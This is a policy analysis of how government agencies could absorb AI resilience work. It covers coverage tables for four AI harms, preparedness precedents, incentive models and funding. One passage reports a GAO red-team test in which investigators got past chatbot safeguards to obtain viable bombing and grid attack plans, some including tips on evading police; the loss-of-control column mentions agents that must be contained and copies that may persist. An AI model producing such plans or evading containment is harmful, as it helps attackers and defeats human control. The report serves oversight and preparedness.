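For each function, an official can ask whether an agency performs it now and whether that agency has the necessary legal power and technical skill. If one agency meets all three conditions, the function is covered. It is covered with an addition if an agency does similar work but lacks something the government could supply, such as a few specialists, a new legal power or an agreement with an AI developer. It is uncovered if no agency does anything close, or if the missing part is most of the job. Choosing between the last two categories takes judgment, but an addition larger than the team it joins amounts to a new program.

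Officials should not average the three answers, because a cyber agency with excellent engineers but no power to enter a data center cannot contain an AI agent running there.

### Four harms compared

The table applies the procedure to a rich country that has all three kinds of host agency. The ratings are judgments about a typical case, so a government would have to check each one against its own laws and staff.

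| Function | AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals | AI-assisted pathogen | Attack planned with a chatbot | Loss of control of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee | Addition: early access to new models | Addition: tests of models' biological knowledge | Addition: regular tests of chatbots | Uncovered |
| Detect | Addition: monitoring fast enough for AI-run intrusions | Addition: screening of DNA orders | Addition: a route from developers to police | Uncovered |
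| Attribute | Addition: access to developers' records | Addition: access to developers' records | Covered | Uncovered |
| Warn | Covered | Covered | Covered | Addition: advice on what to switch off |
| Contain | Addition: a way to have the agent cut off | Covered | Covered | Uncovered |
| Treat | Covered | Addition: drugs and vaccines for unfamiliar diseases | Covered | Covered |
| Restore | Covered | Covered | Covered | Addition: checks that no copy of the agent remains |
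| Learn | Addition: incident reports that record AI's part | Addition: incident reports that record AI's part | Addition: reports of failed safeguards | Uncovered |

For three of the four harms, existing agencies cover every function at least in part, and the additions needed are mostly small relative to the agencies themselves. Disease surveillance, for instance, detects an unusual cluster of illness whether or not a model helped to design the pathogen. Coverage is weaker at an earlier stage, when someone orders the genetic material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DNA order screening as an example of resilience against biological misuse, and incident response protocols as an example for cyberattacks. It also describes AI resilience efforts so far as uneven and largely untested, which is a reason to treat the existing coverage as provisional.

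*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on AI models whose weights anyone can download, recommends almost exactly what the table lists as an addition. It proposes AI incident teams inside national security, cyber and biosecurity agencies to watch for threats such as AI-generated attack code. It also suggests adding biosecurity exercises to national cybersecurity drills. Downloadable models complicate one rating in the table, because no developer can cut off a model that attackers run on their own computers. Containment then depends on what the hospital can disconnect.

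For loss of control, by contrast, five of the eight functions are not covered. The findings of a pilot study by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, are consistent with this. They planned for four classes of crisis: cyberattacks that use AI, biological attacks that use AI, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power. Within each class, they combined three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to produce eight varied scenarios. For each scenario, they then assessed actions a government might need to take, asking whether each was relevant, whether the government could do it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it.

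Existing institutions could partly absorb the biological and cyber crises but were much less ready for loss of control or the concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so lacking any one of them would defeat the response. The team also ranked the capabilities under several rules a government might use to set priorities, and mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries led under nearly all of them. But the team judged that mobilizing institutions would decide the outcome in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing an AI system already in use, the highest share of any capability. Host agencies are good at general coordination, which probably would not settle the worst cases.

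These numbers are tentative because Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities they identified, with at most two ratings each. They treat the results as an illustration of the method. Their raters also relied on much the same literature as everyone else, so their agreement with the table is weaker support than it looks.

### What GAO's chatbot test adds

The column on chatbots draws on a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, investigators tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms produced a plan with targets, timing and methods,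 each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards led to refusals, removed text or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

GAO notes that the information was not new. The platforms turned it into a workable plan in hours instead of weeks or months. This matters for the choice of host agency because the attacker still has to obtain materials, travel and act. Police, bomb squads, hospitals and grid operators can deal with an explosion planned with a chatbot as they would any other, without knowing machine learning.

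Faster planning leaves police less time to notice a plot. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that both platforms given the bombing scenario suggested ways to avoid police attention. It also reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. The company that runs the chatbot may be the only party that sees a plan take shape, so it would be useful to add a way for the company to alert police, with rules on when it may share a private conversation.

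The test shows that such plans are obtainable, but not how often or how much they would help. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, said the results are not a statistically significant sample (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). Investigators ran each platform once, on one scenario. GAO calls a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out, and its investigators did not try every step. They also found that one platform misplaced roads on a map and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the target. A larger trial in which some testers had only a search engine would better show what the chatbots add.

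The companies said they had improved their systems since the spring. Anthropic could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). GAO made no recommendations, so the test gave no agency a new task. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans a hearing on AI risks in early 2027.

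### The precedent of terrorism and natural disasters

American officials faced a similar problem after September 11, 2001, when they had to decide how far preparing for terrorism required different capabilities from preparing for floods and fires. The Department of Homeland Security listed 36 things that first responders should be able to do. Auditors reviewed the descriptions for GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) and found that 30 of the 36 applied to both terrorist attacks and natural or accidental disasters. The department agreed with the count. Its own analysis had found that about 80 percent of responders' tasks would be needed in every scenario.

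| Type of capability | Shared by all hazards | Specific to terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Common to everything (communications, planning) | 2 | 0 |
| Prevention | 0 | 5 |
| Protection | 4 | 1 |
| Response | 21 | 0 |
| Recovery | 3 | 0 |

The overlap therefore lay almost entirely in responding to emergencies and limiting their damage beforehand. All five prevention capabilities, including intelligence analysis and the detection of weapons materials, concerned terrorism alone, because natural disasters have no perpetrators to stop. One expert told GAO that managing the Pentagon site on September 11 had consisted of five familiar tasks: responding to a plane crash, a building fire and a collapsed structure, working a crime scene, and controlling crowds.

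First responders mostly agreed. Of the 54 departments that answered a question about response, 37 said responding to terrorism was similar to responding to other disasters, but 29 of the 52 that answered about prevention said preventing it was different. GAO did not choose the departments at random, so these proportions describe only those that answered.

AI harms follow nearly the same pattern. For the four harms in the table, existing agencies cover warning, treatment and restoration in nine of twelve cases, but they never fully cover foresight or detection. Containment is the main exception, because stopping a runaway AI agent requires knowledge of that agent.

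The figure of 30 out of 36 is also easy to misuse. It counts animal health and intelligence analysis equally, and broad headings such as "planning" will look shared in almost any comparison. Terrorist attacks made up 12 of the 15 scenarios that produced the list, and a list that started from AI scenarios would probably contain more capabilities that no fire department has. An agency may also have a capability but not enough of it. GAO pointed out that a terrorist attack might require more capabilities at once, or more staff and equipment for each.

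A plan for one hazard can fail against a very similar one. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations covered nearly every function on paper, but the virus that arrived was a different respiratory virus, and the plans had not allowed for people who spread it without symptoms.

### Checking whether "covered" is true

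Attaching measurable indicators to the ratings could help catch such mistakes. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, grouped into vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services), coping capacity (the means to respond and recover, such as medical stockpiles) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies, such as training more security specialists). For example, the rate at which organizations install security updates would help check the "contain" function for hospitals, and the size of stockpiles would help check "treat" for a pathogen.

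The framework was tried on Australia with public data. The country is in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet only 15 percent of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. It has the top score for real-time disease surveillance and reporting in a global health index, but did not require companies to screen DNA orders. Only two of six hospitals in a Queensland survey had trained for a chemical or biological incident in the previous year. International rankings mostly reward laws, institutions and plans, so they have the same bias toward policy outputs as the climate adaptation record. Compliance rates and training records come closer to measuring outcomes.

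Some of the indicators are crude. For example, the number of Australians with accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, stands in for the supply of security professionals. Gandhi and colleagues also had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable data from other countries, so they could list areas for improvement but not say whether Australia was ready. They considered a category for loss of control, the harm that existing agencies cover worst, but left it out because definitions were too undeveloped for anyone to know what to measure.

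Government data will miss functions that companies perform. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt the same framework to companies that supply AI agents. A company adds to vulnerability as more of society depends on its agents. It adds to coping capacity if it gives customers tools to notice a failing agent and helps them deal with it. They applied their indicators to Microsoft's public documents, which record what the company promises but can't show whether the tools work when a customer such as a hospital needs them.

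### What a shared measure saves

Suppose that a network upgrade for a group of hospitals costs $40 million. All the figures here are invented. Each year there is a 5 percent chance of an outage caused by AI, which would cost $600 million, and a 20 percent chance of an ordinary ransomware attack, which would cost $150 million. The upgrade reduces the loss from either event by 40 percent. The expected saving is the reduction multiplied by the probability and the loss:

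- AI-caused outage: 0.40 × 0.05 × $600 million = $12 million a year
- Ordinary ransomware: 0.40 × 0.20 × $150 million = $12 million a year

If the upgrade lasts three years, it saves $36 million from each kind of attack, ignoring interest. An AI resilience fund that counted only AI harm would reject the $40 million upgrade, and so would a health ministry that counted only ordinary ransomware, even though the total savings would be $72 million. The best argument for counting co-benefits is that offices that consider only their own objectives will turn down measures worth buying.

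The ordinary saving is also more reliable. Hospitals and insurers have years of ransomware claims to learn from, while the 5 percent for AI is a guess. If the true figure were 2.5 percent, the AI saving would fall to $6 million a year, and the upgrade would still save $54 million over three years. If instead AI agents got past most of the new defenses, so that the upgrade reduced their harm by only 10 percent, it would save even less over three years, $45 million, which is barely more than the cost.

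Now suppose the hospitals had already budgeted for the upgrade. They would save $24 million a year with or without the new decision, so it adds no benefit for either AI risk or ordinary ransomware. Paying for the upgrade from an AI resilience fund would free $40 million of the hospitals' own money, and the fund's effect would be whatever they bought with it.

Most real cases lie between. If there was an even chance that the hospitals would have bought the upgrade anyway, the expected additional saving is half of the total, or $12 million a year. If they had planned to buy it two years later, only those two years count, and the additional saving is $48 million. If the upgrade was certain, new money can still pay for additions to it. For example, a yearly recovery drill that cost $2 million and raised the reduction in losses from 40 to 50 percent would save another $3 million on each kind of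 attack, for an additional saving of $6 million.

Two mistakes can inflate the savings in such calculations. An analyst may enter a ransomware attack carried out by an AI agent, like the one Sysdig reported, in both lines when it belongs in only one. The cyber agency and the health ministry may also each claim the full $24 million in their annual reports.

The other mistake is to leave out the losses that protective measures can themselves cause. The number of software flaws found in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, partly because AI tools help researchers find them, and organizations now rush to install patches. Lichtenberg describes a week that month in which systems failed at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, several banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA outage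 to patching and the other failures to separate maintenance and technical changes. "That speed and scale of change is itself a source of failure," said Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive. In the hospital example, a 2 percent yearly chance that a faulty update causes a $150 million outage would reduce the annual savings by $3 million.

### Real cases of one program serving another

The American grants that followed September 11 were a missed opportunity to measure co-benefits. The Department of Homeland Security gave state and local governments $11.3 billion over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism. Local officials told GAO that this emphasis was too heavy, and they tried to buy equipment and training that would also serve in the emergencies they faced more often. The department allowed this and made its rules clearer on the point in 2005. But the country had no common standards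 for how well first responders should perform, so it was difficult to tell how much the money had improved preparedness for terrorism, let alone for floods.

In 2012 Nigeria opened an emergency operations center to run its campaign against polio. When a traveler from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of about 21 million people, on July 20, 2014, the health ministry set up an Ebola center on the same pattern. It put the polio center's deputy manager in charge and moved over doctors trained in epidemiology. Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues described the result that October in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak — Nigeria*, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published. Twenty people fell ill and eight died. Health workers made about 18,500 visits to check on 894 people who might have caught the disease. The World Health Organization declared the outbreak over on October 20.

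The polio campaign had given managers experience running an emergency together and taught staff how to find people and keep visiting them. These skills carried over to Ebola within days. Nigeria therefore already covered much of the "detect" and "contain" functions, but it had to add specialized treatment, which the campaign had not prepared anyone to provide.

We can't know how many lives the polio center saved, because we can't observe the same outbreak in Lagos without it. Shuaib, the lead author, had also led the response, so the paper is not an independent assessment. Other things helped, including a private hospital that refused to discharge the first patient and a laboratory in Lagos that could test for the virus. Senegal also contained the virus that year, though its task was easier because it had only one patient, an imported case.

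Additionality also matters here, because new spending should be credited only with the benefits it adds. The center's value against Ebola was a co-benefit of money spent on polio, and it could not be credited to a new Ebola fund because the center already existed. Similarly, a government that gives AI work to its cyber agency can count what it saves by not paying for a second warning network, but not the good the existing network was already doing.

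Research on climate adaptation has produced the broadest estimates of co-benefits. In *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* (2025), the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, examined 320 investments worth a total of $133 billion in 12 countries. It counted losses avoided when a disaster strikes, economic gains such as higher crop yields, and wider social and environmental gains. Over ten years, these benefits came to more than $10 for every dollar invested. An earlier report by the Global Commission on Adaptation, *Adapt Now* (2019), estimated that different kinds of measures return between $2 and $10 per dollar.

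The institute took its figures largely from appraisals, in which planners set out a project's expected benefits before it is built. Planners write appraisals partly to win funding, so they have a reason to be optimistic, and weak projects that never reached appraisal are missing from the figures. But only 8 percent of the appraisals put a monetary value on all the expected benefits, which could make the total too low. A harder problem is additionality, or whether the benefits would have occurred without the adaptation money. An irrigation system raises yields in ordinary years as well as in droughts, and a farm ministry might have built it anyway. In that case, neither the higher yields nor the drought protection is a return on adaptation spending.

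## How a new priority loses out inside an existing agency

An agency given AI resilience work may not do it, even if its staff think the work is important. Staff may put their effort into the tasks their superiors measure, or the law may tie their budget to older purposes. The new work may be no one's responsibility. Managers may relabel existing work as AI resilience, and a change of leadership may give the agency a different mission. Each problem has different signs and needs a different remedy.

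### Effort follows measurement

Economists often explain why people favor tasks that are measured with a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so critics of such plans expect teachers to neglect what the tests leave out.

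A simple version of the model fits a cyber team that divides its time between closing ordinary incidents and preparing for an AI event that has never happened. Each person spends t₁ hours a week on incidents and t₂ hours on preparation. Superiors can count closed incidents, and they reward each hour of that work at a rate *a*, through budgets, promotions or praise. They cannot observe how good the preparation is, so they do not reward it. Staff still have some motive of their own, *m*, to prepare, because they think it matters. The effort costs them

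C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂

where *k*, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the tasks compete. The higher it is, the more an hour on one task adds to the strain of an hour on the other. Staff add hours to each task until the last hour costs them as much as it brings:

- Incidents: a = t₁ + k·t₂
- Preparation: m = t₂ + k·t₁

Solving the two equations gives

- t₁ = (a − k·m) / (1 − k²)
- t₂ = (m − k·a) / (1 − k²)

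The reward for closing incidents appears in the second solution with a minus sign. Raising it therefore reduces preparation, even if nobody wanted that. With k = 0.5 and m = 6, both invented, the hours are:

| Reward for incident work (a) | Hours on incidents | Hours on preparation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The team works longer and closes more incidents as its preparation disappears, so its superiors would probably think that it was improving.

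Suppose an hour of incident work is worth 10 to the public and an hour of preparation is worth 8. A manager who thought only about incidents would set the reward at 10 and get about 1.3 hours of preparation. If closed incidents measure incident work perfectly, the best reward in this example is the value of incident work minus *k* times the value of preparation, or 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. The manager should therefore reward the measured task at less than its worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if the tasks compete completely for attention and the unmeasured one is essential, the best reward for the measured task is zero.

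The result depends on the tasks competing. If *k* is negative, practice at one task makes the other easier, and rewarding incident work increases preparation. This is plausible for some technical skills, since an engineer who traces ordinary intrusions also learns to trace AI-run ones. Rehearsing a week-long outage with hospitals mainly takes time, so incident work is less likely to make it easier. The model also describes individuals who respond to pay. Civil servants seldom earn commissions, so it applies to agencies only to the extent that budgets and careers have a similar effect.

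One answer is to measure preparation too, but the easiest things to count are seldom the most useful. In the early 2000s, US states had to meet 14 critical benchmarks for bioterrorism preparedness. According to GAO's *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Programs*, most had set up an advisory committee and connected 90 percent of their population to a health alert network, but few had finished a statewide or regional response plan. The benchmarks may not have caused this difference, since a committee takes less work than a plan, but a count of benchmarks met would have hidden it.

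### Money for older purposes

Legal limits on spending can stop work that everyone supports. Amsterdam's water managers, for example, treated sewage fees as money they could not spend on new kinds of paving. A cyber agency whose budget is only for defending government networks would have the same difficulty paying to protect hospitals.

A legislature can also add duties without adding money. In *Running Aground* (2007), the legal scholar Cuéllar describes a case at the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms. Between 1973 and 1994, the number of licensed gun dealers rose from 152,232 to 250,833, while the number of inspectors fell from 826 to 800. The bureau also had to trace guns from crime scenes, and lawmakers pressed it to help with more prosecutions. The share of dealers it inspected fell from 54.7 percent in 1969 to 4.8 percent in 1998, far more than the growth in dealers can explain.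 Cuéllar argues that legislators hostile to the bureau used the extra duties to weaken gun regulation without repealing it.

### A task without an owner

Departments can agree that a task matters and still leave it to one another, as in the Dutch cities. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason to settle who is responsible. They extend their model to an employer who divides many small tasks between two workers. Under some simplifying assumptions, they find that each task should have only one owner, with one worker getting the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other getting the rest. For a cyber agency, this means that the person in charge of preparing for AI incidents should not also answer for the number of ordinary incidents closed.

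An agency may not want the task at all. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies sometimes resist new work that conflicts with their existing mission, even when it would give them more power. His example, as the blogger davekasten summarizes it, is the US Social Security Administration. Its staff took pride in sending checks to retired people, and the agency went through a crisis of purpose when it also had to administer disability benefits. Staff at a health ministry might react the same way if they were assigned to study AI agents.

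### Old work under a new label

A host agency can also meet a new target by reclassifying what it already does. The largest documented case is the European Union's climate spending. Agence Europe reported that the European Commission chose to devote a share of the whole EU budget to climate action instead of creating a separate climate fund. The target for 2014 to 2020 was 20 percent, and the Commission reported spending 216 billion euros, or 20.1 percent. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimated that the Commission had overstated this spending by at least 72 billion euros, which would put the true share at around 13 percent.

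The Commission gave each type of spending a coefficient of 0, 40 or 100 percent, according to its expected contribution to climate goals. At 40 percent, a project costing 10 million euros counts as 4 million euros of climate spending. The auditors found that many coefficients were too generous:

- **Village renewal:** The Commission applied 40 percent to a program for basic services and village renewal. Of 17 projects that the auditors sampled, ten were local roads and two had a link to climate action.
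- **Railways:** Similar rail projects counted at 100 percent under one fund and 40 percent under others.
- **Transport and energy links:** The Commission applied a later set of coefficients to projects from 2014 to 2020, which raised one fund's climate contribution by 91 percent, from 11 billion to 21 billion euros.

More than 80 percent of the overstatement came from farm spending. The Commission also counted mostly planned or committed money, some of which might never be spent, and did not subtract spending that harmed the climate. The auditors call their figures indicative because they too had to judge how much a railway or an organic farm contributes to climate goals. But the examples show that an institution can meet a target for a share of spending largely through how it counts the money.

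An earmark did not end the problem. Member states had to reserve at least 37 percent of their money from the EU's COVID-19 recovery fund for climate action, and the Commission put the planned share at 42.5 percent, or 275 billion of 648 billion euros. The European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024) criticized the reporting as disconnected from actual costs and results. Eunews reported that the auditors thought the climate figure might be at least 34.5 billion euros too high. Subtracting that amount leaves 37.1 percent, barely above the minimum. The proposed budget for 2028 to 2034 still relies on estimates, and the auditors' *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026) warned that the figures may continue to be overstated.

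Relabeling would be at least as easy with AI. Because AI agents attack networks, a cyber agency could truthfully count its entire network-monitoring budget as AI resilience without adding anything.

### A host that changes its mission

The creation of the US Department of Homeland Security changed the missions of many agencies at once. President George W. Bush first opposed a new department, then supported one that combined the functions of 22 agencies, with nearly a quarter of a million employees. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, stress that he also pledged not to raise overall spending. Taking on security duties without a promise of more money all but forced the agencies to take resources from older work. Cohen and colleagues think the White House partly wanted this result, though they leave it to historians to decide how deliberate it was. They add that the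 merger harmed some work that mattered for security.

The Coast Guard, the department's largest agency, also polices fishing, enforces safety rules on ships and responds to oil spills. Cuéllar collected figures on what happened to this work:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of boats and aircraft protecting marine life | To March 2003, from levels before September 11 | Down 33% |
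| Hours on marine safety | Same | Down 43% |
| Hours on environmental protection | Same | Down 64% |
| Hours on security work | 2005, from levels before September 11 | Up 1,200% |
| Spending on environmental protection | 2001 to 2005 | From over $250 million to under $150 million |
| Share of the whole department's resources used for missions other than homeland security | 2003 to 2006 | From 40% to 10% |

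The three falls in hours came too early for the merger to have had much effect, because the Coast Guard joined the department about a year and a half after the attacks. The attacks and the duties that followed are a better explanation. The merger may have made the cuts last, as Cuéllar argues, since the new department gave environmental protection less importance and spending on it stayed low. The Coast Guard later reported slight increases in hours for some older missions, including fisheries. It also reported meeting some of its goals, but it judged fisheries enforcement by the share of boarded vessels that were obeying the rules. That share can rise while the Coast Guard boards fewer vessels and more of the vessels it doesn't board break the rules.

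Congress had foreseen the danger to the Coast Guard's older functions. The House committee overseeing the bill voted to keep the agency out of the department, and legislators later added provisions to protect those functions. But the law still let the department's secretary redirect the agency's work. The administration also created offices in the department for narcotics enforcement and privacy but none for environmental and safety work, so no senior official was responsible for defending that work.

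In *Turf Wars*, O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues (2015) instead blame the department's troubles on the division of oversight among many congressional committees, which they say leaves the department's leaders less time to do their jobs. In a book on regulators with competing missions, Carrigan studies failures such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Sam Batkins, who reviewed the book, concludes from it that "goal ambiguity alone didn't cause regulatory failure." The risk of combining missions therefore depends on an agency's leaders, money and internal structure.

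Moving a neglected task to a different agency can also help it. In the late 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt sought to move the Public Health Service out of the Treasury, where health was among the lowest priorities, and into a new agency that would support it. Leaders can hold back an agency without formally changing its mission. In *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, the environmental group NRDC accuses the Homeland Security leadership of paralyzing the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) by requiring the secretary to approve payments above $100,000, down from $25 million.

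### When the new priority crowds out the old

At the Coast Guard, the new priority displaced older ones. Critics of mainstreaming usually fear that the new priority will be neglected, but the multitask model allows for either outcome, because effort goes to whichever task superiors reward. Few people outside the field now ask a health ministry how well it has prepared for AI incidents. After an AI-run attack that killed many patients, ministers might ask about little else, and the ministry could neglect ordinary computer failures.

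Something similar may have happened in American public health after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The federal government gave state health departments about $1 billion to prepare for terrorism and other emergencies. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, a professional body, surveyed the departments just before the money arrived and again in 2004. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists' *2004 National Assessment of Epidemiologic Capacity* (2004) compares the 38 states and the District of Columbia that answered both times:

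| Field | Change in number of epidemiologists |
|---|---|
| All fields | Up by 343, or 27% |
| Terrorism preparedness | From 115 to 234 |
| Infectious disease | Almost none, at about 630 |
| Environmental health | Down 2% |
| Injury | Down 6% |
| Occupational health | Down 38% |

Chronic disease, maternal and child health, and oral health gained staff. Terrorism preparedness accounted for only about a third of the overall increase, so the new money did not simply move staff out of other fields. Yet state officials thought their capacity had fallen in six of eight fields, including chronic disease, according to CDC's *Assessment of Epidemiologic Capacity in State and Territorial Health Departments*. One possible reason is that staff kept their old job titles while spending time on terrorism preparedness. The Council was concerned that states were using their own resources to support terrorism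 work, and that they would have less freedom to set priorities because the federal share of epidemiology funding had risen from 61 to 73 percent.

The drop in occupational health was large only in percentage terms. The departments surveyed in 2004 had a combined 51 epidemiologists in that field, so the comparison states could have lost at most about 30. State hiring freezes and budget deficits may have caused some of the losses, and there was no comparison group of states that went without the federal money.

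The counts are also uncertain. Shipp's *Terrorism Preparedness in State Health Departments* reported that the number of epidemiology workers in infectious disease and terrorism preparedness across all 50 states rose from 366 in 2001 to 848 in 2003. But the Council had counted about 745 epidemiologists in those two fields in 2001, in only 38 states and the District of Columbia. The surveys evidently did not count the same people, and Shipp notes that responsibilities were changing too fast to categorize workers consistently. The declines of 2 and 6 percent are too small to mean much when the counts are this uncertain.

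The Council recommended much wider dual use of the new resources, so that people hired for emergencies could also strengthen ordinary public health. It also wanted states to stop diverting infectious disease staff to terrorism work, except for short-term planning. These recommendations would protect the older work, but they make it harder to tell whether the new priority is getting the effort the government paid for.

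### Dedicated units that other agencies can ignore

A separate AI unit would prevent some of this dilution, but defenders of mainstreaming reply that other agencies may ignore it. The unit could write a good plan for AI-run attacks on hospitals and still have no power to make a hospital rehearse it. Rotterdam's climate bureau had a similar problem with its adaptation strategy.

American counterterrorism policy had the same problem before the merger. In the late 1990s the White House had a national coordinator, who worked with the budget office to check that departments' programs and spending met the president's goals. RAND's *Organizing for Homeland Security* describes such policy areas as particularly challenging for presidents to coordinate. After September 11, Tom Ridge ran a homeland security office in the White House, and critics doubted that it had enough authority. The administration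 replied that Ridge met the president three or more times a day, according to a Wilson Center account. But Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

Access to a president is a weak basis for a lasting program because it depends on the president's attention. A dedicated unit needs some power over other agencies, such as a say in their budgets or a rule that they must respond to its recommendations. Even then, hospitals and emergency services must do most of the work, so the unit needs someone inside each host agency who is responsible for it.

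### Signs and remedies

Each mechanism produces evidence that an auditor or legislator can look for before an AI incident shows that the preparation was missing.

| Mechanism | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Effort follows measurement | Ordinary results improve while drills slip and AI staff work on other incidents | A named owner with reserved staff hours, whom superiors do not judge on ordinary incidents |
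| Money for older purposes | Staff agree on a measure but no budget may pay for it, or new duties come without funds | An earmark, plus legal permission to use existing funds |
| No owner | Several agencies mention the task in their plans and none can name who runs it | A named owner with authority to commit money and staff |
| Relabeling | Reported AI spending jumps but staff, equipment and activities stay the same | Separate reporting of actual and additional spending |
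| Change of mission | Leaders move staff, change performance goals or delay approvals | A specific legal duty, with reports straight to the legislature |

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer who cannot measure a task can still encourage it by limiting workers' other activities. An agency can do this by reserving staff hours for AI risk. In an emergency it will need its AI staff for ordinary incidents too, so any rule reserving their hours should allow that but set a date for their return.

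An earmark protects money from other uses only if it is narrowly defined. "At least 37 percent for climate action" left far more room to count loosely related spending than "two recovery drills a year at each major hospital" would. A legal duty needs the same precision. The Coast Guard's experience suggests that a general instruction to preserve a function gives little protection if the same law lets the department head move the resources.

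Separate reports should also record spending that works against the goal. France's government rates items in its national budget from −1 (unfavorable to the environment) to 3 (most favorable). For AI resilience, a health ministry could report its spending both on recovery drills and on AI systems that hospitals cannot operate without.

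## How long the money lasts

An agency that keeps its AI staff on AI work also needs money to pay them in later years. Governments can fund these staff in four main ways. The legislature can vote a dedicated appropriation, which is a sum for a separate AI program. The host agency can use part of its base budget, which covers its staff and routine work. The legislature can earmark part of the host agency's budget for AI. The money can also come from outside the ordinary budget, through fees or philanthropy.

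| Source of money | Who can cut it | How quickly | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated appropriation | The legislature, by leaving it out of the budget; the executive, by withholding payment | At the next budget, or within weeks if the executive acts | Very visibly, because the program has its own name and budget line |
| Share of the host's base budget | The host's managers, by reassigning staff; the legislature, by cutting the whole host | At any time | Hardly at all, unless the host reports AI spending separately |
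| Earmark inside the host | The legislature, by deleting or loosening it; the executive, by delaying payment | At the next budget, or sooner if payments slow down | Visibly, though a delay attracts less notice than a deletion |
| Fees | Whoever sets the fee, usually a legislature or regulator | Slowly, because a change usually takes a new rule | Visibly to the people who pay |
| Philanthropy | The donor's board | When current grants end | Only if the donor publishes its decisions |

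A separate budget line makes a program easier both to defend and to cut. If the AI work is funded from a base budget, managers can end it by not replacing an engineer who leaves.

Fees depend less on yearly politics. Enschede and Zwolle paid for climate adaptation with sewage fees, which residents owe whether or not politicians care about the climate. A fee on companies that sell AI agents could similarly pay for hospital recovery drills, and it would raise more money as the use of agents grew. But the companies would have a strong reason to lobby against it, and officials can interpret a fee's purpose very narrowly, as Amsterdam's water managers did.

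### Preparedness grants since 2002

The US has a long record of earmarking health grants for emergency preparedness, starting with the roughly $1 billion states received after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Two programs now continue this funding. Public Health Emergency Preparedness, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), supports health departments' laboratories, disease surveillance and staff. The Hospital Preparedness Program, run by another office of the US health department, supports local coalitions of hospitals, ambulance services and public agencies.

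In fiscal year 2024, the first program awarded $654 million and the second $240 million, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). The total, $894 million, is about a tenth less than the $1 billion of 2002. But consumer prices rose by about 74 percent from 2002 to 2024, so that $1 billion was worth about $1.74 billion in 2024 dollars. States and hospitals were getting about half as much in real terms, an average loss of 3 percent a year. If the 2002 figure left out some of the hospital money, the real decline was steeper.

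Funding tends to jump after a crisis and then lose value. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes CDC's core budget as relatively flat from 2011 to 2021, at roughly $6.5 billion to $8 billion, until increases in 2022 and 2023, after COVID-19 struck. Prices rose by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2021, so a budget that stayed flat in dollars lost about a sixth of its purchasing power. Some of the money that follows a crisis is also temporary, and health departments cannot keep trained staff on money that lasts only as long as the emergency. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2025), a public health advocacy group's request for more funding, warns that many states face "funding cliffs" as emergency supplements expire.

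The hospital grants have also survived an attempt to end them. Infection Control Today's *The Chopping Block* (2025) reported that the White House proposed eliminating the program in May 2025. Congress instead raised the budget line that contains it from $305.1 million to $307.1 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2026). This 0.7 percent increase was almost certainly smaller than inflation.

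The executive branch could still delay the money without action by Congress. States expected their 2025 hospital grants in July, but Healthbeat (2025) reported that the health department, which was cutting its own staff, did not release most of the money until late September. A three-month delay does not appear in yearly budget figures, but a state that pays its planners from the grant has to find other money for their salaries or lay them off.

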